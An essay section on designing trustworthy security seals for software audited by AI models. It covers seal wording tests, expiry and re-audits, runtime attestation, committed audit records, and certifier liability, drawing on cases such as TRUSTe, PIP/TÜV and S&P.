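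A version of Windows once earned a Common Criteria certificate at a fairly high level, but the evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile. An office connected to the internet doesn't meet that assumption, because attackers can try to reach it. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, cite the certificate to show that the level means little to a buyer who doesn't know the conditions.

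Janovsky and colleagues, who work at the same university as Bakhtina, matched public records of vulnerabilities with 5,356 current and expired Common Criteria certificates. They found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability. That is probably an undercount, because their software looked only for close matches between product names. In a sample they checked by hand, 89% of the software's matches were right.

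Excluding smartcards, whose makers rarely use the public records, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. Some of these flaws lay outside what the laboratory evaluated, and outsiders kept looking long after the evaluation ended, so 59% is not the share of flaws that laboratories missed. But a buyer who reads the certificate as a description of the product's current security is relying on a document that can't include any of these later discoveries.

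The other 41% of the flaws were public before certification, which is at least as concerning. One vendor did not fix three such flaws until three years after its product was certified. Other vendors argued in their updates that a flaw fell outside the certificate's scope, but gave their reasons in a report that the public can't read.

Products at higher assurance levels, which involve more scrutiny, had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect link), but the number of vulnerabilities barely changed. A buyer who pays extra for a higher level may well get milder flaws, but shouldn't expect fewer of them.

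Bakhtina suggests that a purchasing manager spend the first hour with a certificate looking for the exact product name and version, the assurance level and the threats it covers, the configuration the laboratory evaluated, and what the vendor declared out of scope. She thinks someone new to the scheme could need more than an hour. The manager can't learn from the documents whether the certificate is still active or how the product compares with its rivals.

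*UK cybersecurity managers question speed-focused certification programs* (SC Media, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey by the firm IO in which 87% of UK cybersecurity managers doubted the credibility of certification programmes that put speed first. Of all those surveyed, 21% said that certificates can quickly become obsolete after an audit. But it is easy to express doubt in a survey, and managers still need certificates to win contracts. DeepDelver's account of customers who accepted a SOC 2 report without reading it is probably a better guide to what busy companies do.

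### What recognition is worth to a lab

The evidence on brands could tempt a lab to sell seals on the strength of its name. Millions of people know ChatGPT or Claude, but few owners of small firms have heard of METR or Apollo Research. If the invoicing firm wants a seal that sells subscriptions, it will probably choose the lab's, even if the evaluator's audit is better. Yet the lab is famous for its chatbot rather than for auditing. Norton's name similarly sold a seal about encryption, though most people know Norton for its antivirus software.

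Suppose a thorough audit costs the lab $30,000, as in the earlier examples, and a quick one costs $5,000. If buyers respond only to the name, the invoicing firm will pay $50,000 for either, and the lab makes $20,000 on the thorough audit and $45,000 on the quick one. Only the risk of blame then gives the lab a financial reason to be thorough. With $50 million of damage at stake, the quick audit becomes the less profitable choice once it raises the yearly chance of blame by more than 0.05 percentage points. That threshold is low enough that a lab that expected outsiders to trace failures back to its seals would do the work properly. Otherwise, a thorough audit would cost it an extra $25,000 per applicant and bring in no more money.

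Labs have a second reason to hand out marks, because they gain when people use their directories. In *The Value of Platform Endorsement* (2024), Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht analysed a field experiment run by an online freelance marketplace and found that users searched more when they saw the marketplace's own endorsements.

Recognition can help a lab that audits carefully get its findings noticed, and a good audit under a name nobody knows may never influence a purchase. The evidence comes mainly from people buying shoes or books from unfamiliar shops, and a firm choosing where to keep its clients' bank details will probably think for longer. But the small firms that buy invoicing software for $1,000 a year seem more like those shoppers than like Bakhtina's purchasing manager.

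The scope of a claim is harder to convey than a name. The invented statement for the invoicing program covers only attacks on one version by strangers and other customers. A customer who sees "Audited" and a lab's logo may conclude that their data is also safe from the seller's own staff and will stay safe after next week's update. The customer would be wrong even though the certifier had told the truth, much as users were wrong about the padlock.

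### Testing a seal before launch

A certifier can find out how people will read its seal before it sells any. To help design a label for connected devices, *Ask the Experts* (2020) surveyed 22 privacy and security specialists in three rounds about what the label should include, then interviewed 15 people who had bought a connected device. A certifier could similarly show its seal, without explanation, to a dozen or so customers of invoicing software and ask them to say in their own words what they think was checked.

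Asking people which design they like is less useful than testing how well they understand it, because their preferences can change once they use it. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 500 people used four labels to compare light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. The study measured how well and how quickly they understood the labels. At first, participants thought labels with more information would serve them better. After using the labels, they moved towards the ones that took less effort.

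Johnson and colleagues summarise research on food and energy labels, which found that, of the simple formats, people understand lists of facts least well. People like a plain seal of approval, but it leads them to assume that a product with the seal is better than one without, and safer than it is. Grades influence purchases most, which helps only if the grades are right. A sensible design might therefore put one short, specific sentence next to the seal and keep the full statement behind a link.

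The exact sentence matters enough to test by itself. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, did this for device labels, asking 1,371 people how much risk each possible entry conveyed and whether it changed their willingness to buy. None of these experiments tested a sentence about an AI audit, so a certifier would have to compare its own candidates. For the invoicing program they might be:

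- "Audited by" and the name of the lab's model
- "In October 2026 we looked for ways strangers could read your bank details"
- the second sentence followed by "We did not check the seller's staff or later versions"

The certifier would show each version to a different randomly chosen group on an otherwise identical product page. One more group should see no seal, and another should see a made-up one, as in Baymard's survey. Everyone would then answer questions that have correct answers.

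| Question | Right answer for the invoicing seal |
|---|---|
| Did the auditors examine the mobile app? | Yes |
| Did they check whether the seller's staff could steal bank details? | No |
| Does the seal cover the update that comes out next week? | No |
| Did they find every flaw? | Nobody knows |
| Who paid them? | The seller |

The main measure is the share of people who believe the auditors checked something they didn't. If 60% of readers make that mistake with one wording and 45% with another, about 175 people in each group are enough to detect the difference reliably. If people give the same answers about a made-up seal as about the real one, the real seal isn't giving them any information.

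A second test would check whether buyers notice an audit's scope when they spend money. Half the participants would see a seal for an audit of the whole program and half would see one for an audit of only the login page. Both groups would make choices like those in the smart-speaker experiment. If people would pay an extra $90 a year for the first seal and $85 for the second, they would be paying for the logo, and sellers would soon learn to buy the cheaper audit.

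Sales are the wrong measure of success here, though seal providers naturally track them. A team that picks whichever wording sells the most subscriptions may well end up with "Audited by" and a famous name. The certifier should set the highest error rate it will accept before it sees any results, and preferably have an outside group run the test. Professional buyers need a separate version of the test, in which they get the full statement and an hour to find the items on Bakhtina's list.

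The test is worth repeating after launch, especially whenever the certifier changes what the seal covers. For example, surveying Claude users before and after Anthropic narrowed the meaning of its Verified checkmark would have shown how many noticed the change.

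## Renewing the seal, withdrawing it and paying for failures

A seal can become misleading even if its wording stays the same, because the product keeps changing. In the running example, the certifier vouched for version 4.2.2 of the invoicing program on 28 October. If the firm updates its servers every week, customers had stopped using that version by early November.

### How a true seal becomes false

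Suppose each weekly update has a 2% chance of adding a serious flaw. The chance that a year's 52 updates add none is 35%. If the audit found 90% of the serious flaws, the program had a 67% chance of being free of them on the day it got the seal. A year later, without another audit, that chance is 23%.

The program can also change without its maker doing anything. Most software contains components that other people wrote, and many firms set their systems to fetch the newest versions automatically. If the maintainers of one component release a faulty version, the invoicing program can pick up the flaw overnight. A certifier can prevent this by listing the exact version of every component and treating any new version as an update to the program, but it can't stop an outside service, such as the payment provider, from changing.

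A seal can become outdated even if the code doesn't change, because a stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. The certifier's statement "We know of no other such flaws in it" was true when written, but customers will read it as true today. Suppose 500 sealed products each have 0.4 serious flaws left on average, and a new model can find half of those flaws. It would find at least one in about 18% of the products, or roughly 90. Attackers can probably use the new model too, so those products become more dangerous when it comes out, whether or not the certifier runs it.

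### Expiry, re-audits and exact versions

An expiry date is the simplest remedy. Certificates for medical devices in the EU last at most five years, according to a UK government memorandum on a proposal to drop the general limit. Under the proposal, certifiers would instead review devices periodically according to their risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU revised device rules rebalance compliance towards simplification and proportionality* (2026) describes this as continuous surveillance in place of fixed renewals. That could work well for a device whose design rarely changes, if the reviews are done, but even a one-year certificate is long for invoicing software that changes weekly.

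Tying the seal to one exact version by its hash works for software that customers install and keep. If the invoicing program runs on the seller's servers, a seal on version 4.2.2 would be accurate for about a week. Anthropic warns that a connector's developer can change the connector's tools at any time.

Repeating the full $30,000 audit for each of 52 updates a year would cost $1.56 million, against a fee of $50,000. Having a model read only the changes might cost $200 an update, or $10,400 a year, about half the certifier's $20,000 margin. But the model would miss flaws that arise from new and old code together. For example, a new "export" button might call an old function that never checked whose invoices it was exporting, because until then only the firm's own staff could reach it.

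It seems sensible to combine these methods. The seal would expire after a year, and an AI check with access to the whole program would move it to each new version that passes. The certifier would repeat the full audit early if the seller rewrote its login system or the way it stores bank details, or if a clearly stronger model came out. The certifier, not the seller, needs to decide which updates are major enough to require a new audit, because a seller that has to pay for the audit will call very few of them major.

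### What runtime attestation can show

All of this assumes that the certifier knows which version is running. Customers can't compute the hash of a program on someone else's servers, but some recent chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can do it for them. In a process called attestation, the chip computes the hash of the software it loads and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Anyone who trusts the chip maker can then compare the signed hash with that of the audited version.

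TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a draft standard for recording such evidence about AI agents and other programs that handle confidential data. OPAQUE, whose own platform is among those the draft supports, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August OPAQUE handed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) so that no single vendor controls it.

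*TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record gives the model's name and a hash of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the type of chip and its measurement, and a hash of the policy the agent ran under. It also gives the sensitivity of the data, the number of times the agent used a tool, and a hash of the log of those uses. A signature covers the whole record, so nobody can swap out a part unnoticed, and the record links to a public registry that accepts new entries but no deletions.

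A record like this could show the invoicing firm that its server started with the version the certifier audited. It would not show whether that version has flaws, since a program that leaks data also has a hash. The policy hash shows which rules applied, but somebody still has to read them to learn whether they are any good. The hash of the tool log makes later tampering detectable, but a buyer who never gets the log learns only that the agent used a tool three times.

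Attestation is also limited by when the checks happen. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* notes that checks at launch are well established, while continuous checks on a running system remain largely undefined. An intruder who breaks in through a flaw in the approved program may leave the launch measurement unchanged. A seller could also attest one server and send its customers to another, unless the proof is tied to the customer's own connection, a safeguard MITRE's draft covers. Attestation can therefore help a certifier enforce a seal's restriction to a particular version, but the audit still has to show why that version should be trusted.

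### Why certifiers keep seals they should withdraw

A certifier that finds a serious flaw in a product has more to lose by withdrawing a seal than by refusing to grant one. Either way it gives up $20,000 a year if the client leaves, but withdrawing also means announcing that it vouched for a bad product. If that announcement costs it another $100,000 in reputation, and public blame would cost $5 million, withdrawing is the better choice only when the chance of blame exceeds 2.4%, compared with 0.4% for refusing the seal at the start.

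Credit rating agencies faced the same choice when mortgage securities started to fail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, S&P executives complained that the company had declined to downgrade failing assets because it feared losing business. S&P also acknowledged that relevant people at the company knew in 2007 that many of the loans were delinquent and losses were probable, while it kept issuing and confirming good ratings.

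A certifier can avoid this dilemma by not checking again after it grants a seal. It then finds no flaws that would require it to withdraw the seal, and it also saves money. TRUSTe did this for years.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every holder of its privacy seal each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it did not make its clients correct privacy policies that still called it a non-profit.

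TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and said it had done most of the reviews. It paid $200,000, had to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years, and may no longer misrepresent how or when it certifies companies. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed review. Advocacy groups called it far too low to deter anyone, and the FTC replied that it reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the missed reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. If it was only a portion, TRUSTe may have profited from skipping the reviews even though it was caught, eight years after the first missed check. The bad publicity may have hurt it more than the payment did.

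The missed checks began in 2006, the same year that TRUSTe defended its standards against Edelman's study. Outsiders could not easily spot them, but if TRUSTe's public member list had shown the date of each site's last review, anyone could have quickly found the overdue ones.

The FTC could act without proving that any certified site had harmed anyone, because TRUSTe had broken a specific promise. A certifier that promises only to "monitor" its clients is much harder for a regulator to hold to account, so buyers should prefer a seal with a stated schedule for reviews.

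### Recording what the certifier knew

A certifier is more likely to withdraw a bad seal if people could later prove that it knew the seal was bad. If such proof would raise the damage in the example above from $5 million to $20 million, withdrawal becomes the better choice once the chance of blame exceeds 0.6%, instead of 2.4%. But the certifier also has to keep flaws secret until the seller has fixed them.

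Anthropic has a solution to a similar problem. It wants to prove when Claude found a flaw in open-source software without revealing the flaw before the software's maintainers can fix it. Anthropic (2026) describes the method on its dashboard:

1. Anthropic describes the finding in a file with a fixed format. The file includes the project, the exact version of the code, the flaw's location and severity, the steps to reproduce it, and a hash of the code that demonstrates it.
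2. It computes a hash of this file with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and publishes the hash and the date. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file.
3. After reporting the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery to the public entry.
4. When the period for private repairs ends, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and publishes the file.
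5. Anyone can download the file, compute its hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay on the list, marked as withdrawn. It also leaves some corrections visible, such as an advisory number that it published by mistake and struck through.

A certifier could make the same kind of commitment on the day it grants a seal. For the invoicing program, the file would contain the hash of version 4.2.2, the pass mark, the auditing model, the share of lines the model read according to its log, and every finding, including those the certifier chose to tolerate. The certifier would publish the file's hash beside the seal, and the file itself when the seal expired or the firm fixed the last open flaw.

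Suppose bank details leak through the mobile app the following March. If the file lists that flaw as "low severity, fix later", the certifier knew about it and passed the product anyway. If the file doesn't mention it, the auditors probably missed it. The file also protects an honest certifier, which could use it to show that it hadn't hidden anything.

The method has gaps that a designer needs to close. The certifier could leave a finding out of the file, so each auditor should keep a copy. It could also commit to two files, one flattering and one not, and later open whichever suited it, so each seal must have exactly one entry and a fixed date for opening it. A very short file is easy to guess. If it said only "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file. A certifier that runs its own list could alter old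 entries, so outsiders should keep copies or the certifier should use a public registry like TRACE's.

### Who pays for a failure

If a leak costs the invoicing firm's customers money, the firm is the obvious party to pay, but it may not have enough. Its customers will then turn to the certifier. They probably have no contract with the certifier, which will have published a disclaimer, as AIQA did for its scores. To get compensation, they would usually have to show that the certifier was negligent, meaning that it owed them a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss.

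The best-known example involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. European law required a notified body, a private certifier that governments authorise, to approve such devices. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unauthorised gel instead of the approved Nusil.

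TÜV checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, which puts the number of victims at about 400,000. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks, so the victims were unlikely to get compensation from it.

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, describes evidence that TÜV's auditors could have seen. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined, but bought no Nusil gel. It had deleted its purchases of the other gel from its records but left the Nusil figures unchanged, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court agreed that this mismatch called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the other gel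 only when they knew an audit was coming.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the company's job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test implants, that PIP systematically deceived it, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim. The EU's top court held in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, but that they must act when there are signs that a device may break the rules. The French court found that the gel records were such a sign.

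*French PIP/TÜV decision*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that a certifier can owe damages well beyond its contract with the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer's fraud isn't always a defence. Medical devices have their own legislation, so a court might treat a software seal differently. Still, an AI audit would make it harder for a certifier to use the manufacturer's fraud as a defence. If the log shows that the model opened both the purchase records and the production records, the certifier can hardly argue that nobody could have been expected to compare them.

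The women who eventually won their case did not get their money quickly. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2015, and hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The highest court later set the appeal ruling aside. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that 13,456 women could claim and would each get a provisional €3,000, about €40 million in all. The court rejected another 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had the certified model.

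The 2023 ruling made TÜV's fault final but reopened the question of which women it had to compensate. The lower court had counted damage from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. A public, dated record of each certificate and each check would make such disputes easier to settle. A separate decision awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The average was €16,555. If all 13,456 women received that much, the total would be about €223 million.

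PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to void its policy because PIP had lied about the gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that an appeal court made Allianz pay, but only for women who had their operations in mainland France or Monaco, as the policy specified. Most victims lived elsewhere. A law requiring sellers or labs to carry insurance would leave a similar gap unless it also set the minimum cover.

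### The rating agencies' settlements

The credit rating agencies paid to settle claims of deception rather than negligence. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to the US government, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. It agreed to a statement of facts but didn't have to admit wrongdoing, according to PBS. It paid the Californian pension fund CalPERS another $125 million in a separate settlement, according to MReport.

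The main settlement is large compared with TRUSTe's $200,000 but small compared with the roughly $4 trillion of securities that S&P rated between September 2004 and October 2007. S&P paid about 34 cents for every $1,000 it rated.

Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay a settlement of nearly $864 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's* describes how Moody's had used a more lenient standard than the one it had published. Moody's started doing this for some AAA-rated CDOs in 2004, and in 2006 it formally allowed that standard, or an even more lenient one, for all AAA structured products. Many of the banks and issuers knew, but Moody's didn't tell the general market. In October 2007 a senior manager described an initial finding that some of Moody's mortgage ratings were off by four notches.

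If a seal's committed file includes the pass mark, outsiders can catch a lab that quietly changes it. Moody's promised to keep the people who set ratings out of commercial discussions, and to have separate groups develop and review its methods. Its chief executive has to certify compliance for at least five years. A certifier could adopt these rules without being sued first.

### Guarantees

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for a firm that has lost $2,000 because its invoicing software leaked. A certifier could instead promise a fixed sum to anyone who proves that a sealed version contained a serious flaw of the kind the seal covers. The claimant wouldn't have to prove negligence, or even a loss.

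Suppose the guarantee is $100,000 and outsiders prove such a flaw in 2% of sealed products a year. The guarantee then costs the certifier an average of $2,000 a year per seal, which a $20,000 margin covers. If the certifier became lenient and the rate rose to 20%, the guarantee would cost $20,000, the whole margin. Unlike damage to a reputation, this cost keeps growing with every bad seal.

A guarantee also gives outsiders a reason to look for flaws in sealed products, much like the bounty programmes that seem to have helped smart-contract projects. The certifier will be tempted to argue that a flaw fell outside the scope or appeared in a later version, so someone else has to judge claims, using the committed file and the hash of each version as evidence. If the certifier insures itself against claims, it should still have to pay a substantial share of each one. Otherwise, leniency will again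 cost it little until its premium rises.

### The case against heavier liability

Making certifiers pay more for failures can backfire, because they can stop certifying. For example, rating agencies were exempt until July 2010 from the liability that accountants and other experts accept when an issuer quotes them in the legal documents for a bond sale. When the Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. The rules required issuers of most asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings, so public sales of these securities stopped.

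The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave way at once and suspended enforcement of the disclosure rule for six months. In November it extended the suspension indefinitely, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010) reported. The suspension was still in place in January 2022, when campaigners asked the SEC to end it in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

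This shows that powerful certifiers can refuse liability, but it is weaker evidence that nobody would have accepted it. Martha Coakley, the Massachusetts attorney general, argued in *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011) that the SEC could have given the market time to put a price on the liability, or recognised new agencies willing to accept it. The market was shut for only one day. Coakley also pointed out that industry had long predicted ruin from this kind of liability, yet the law had produced no substantial payout in its first 30 years.

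Liability can also make a certifier too cautious, as the rating agencies became after the Dodd-Frank Act. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that the odds of a false warning, a low rating on a corporate bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times higher after the act. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, which suggests that investors took the warnings less seriously. In industries where Moody's and S&P faced the least competition from Fitch and so had the most reputation to protect, the odds of a false warning were more than eight times higher. A famous lab might overreact in the same way. The study covers less than two years after the act, while the economy was recovering from a crisis, so the law may not explain all of the change.

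Stricter rules can also slow certifiers down. After the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, manufacturers submitted 28,489 applications by February 2025 but received only 12,177 certificates, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Most certificates took 13 to 18 months. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports on a study that found more than half of EU device makers had cut their product range to cope. These rules concern how certifiers must work more than what they must pay, but heavy liability would probably have a similar effect. Software updated weekly would change about 78 times during an 18-month certification.

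If a certifier had to cover every loss from a flaw it missed, fees would rise most for the products where an audit matters most. If the chance of such a loss is 0.5% a year and a leak at the invoicing firm would cost $10 million, the certifier would have to add $50,000 to the firm's fee, doubling it. For a hospital's billing system with $100 million at stake, it would have to add $500,000, and it would probably turn the hospital away.

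It seems right to treat missed flaws and false statements differently. Even a careful auditor misses some flaws, so a modest fixed guarantee is enough to cover them. But no liability cap or disclaimer should protect a certifier that claims a check it never did or hides a flaw it knew about. Honest certifiers wouldn't need to raise their fees to cover this liability, since they can avoid it by telling the truth.

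### What the invoicing firm's customers should see

The seal's page should be updated whenever the facts change. In an invented example, the certifier missed a flaw that a stronger model found in March.

| Moment | Line under the logo | Text on the seal's page |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, 28 October 2026 | "Current version checked" | "We audited version 4.2.2 for ways strangers or other customers could reach your bank details. We did not check the seller's staff. This seal expires on 28 October 2027. The seller paid for the audit." |
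| Update, 4 November 2026 | "Update not yet checked" | "The seller is now running version 4.2.3. We last confirmed version 4.2.2, and the seal is on hold until we have checked the changes." |
| Withdrawal, 9 March 2027 | "Seal withdrawn" | "Versions 4.2.2 to 4.6.0 let one customer open another's invoices. The flaw was there when we audited the program, and we missed it. If you used the program between October and March, tell your clients that others may have seen their bank details. You can claim under our guarantee until 9 March 2028." |

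The logo has to load from the certifier's server so the seller can't keep displaying an old one. If the certifier checks each update before it goes live, customers will rarely see "Update not yet checked".

Withdrawing a seal can alert attackers to a flaw, as Van Goethem and colleagues found with website seals. The certifier can reduce this risk by putting the seal on hold as soon as it confirms the flaw, using the same notice it shows for any update it hasn't yet checked. It can then explain the reason after the firm has repaired the program. The hold should have a short limit, perhaps two weeks, so that the certifier can't use it to avoid ever announcing a withdrawal.

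Customers who bought the program because of its seal may not look at the seal again for years. When the certifier withdraws the seal, it should therefore require the firm to e-mail them, and it should keep the page online after the logo has gone.
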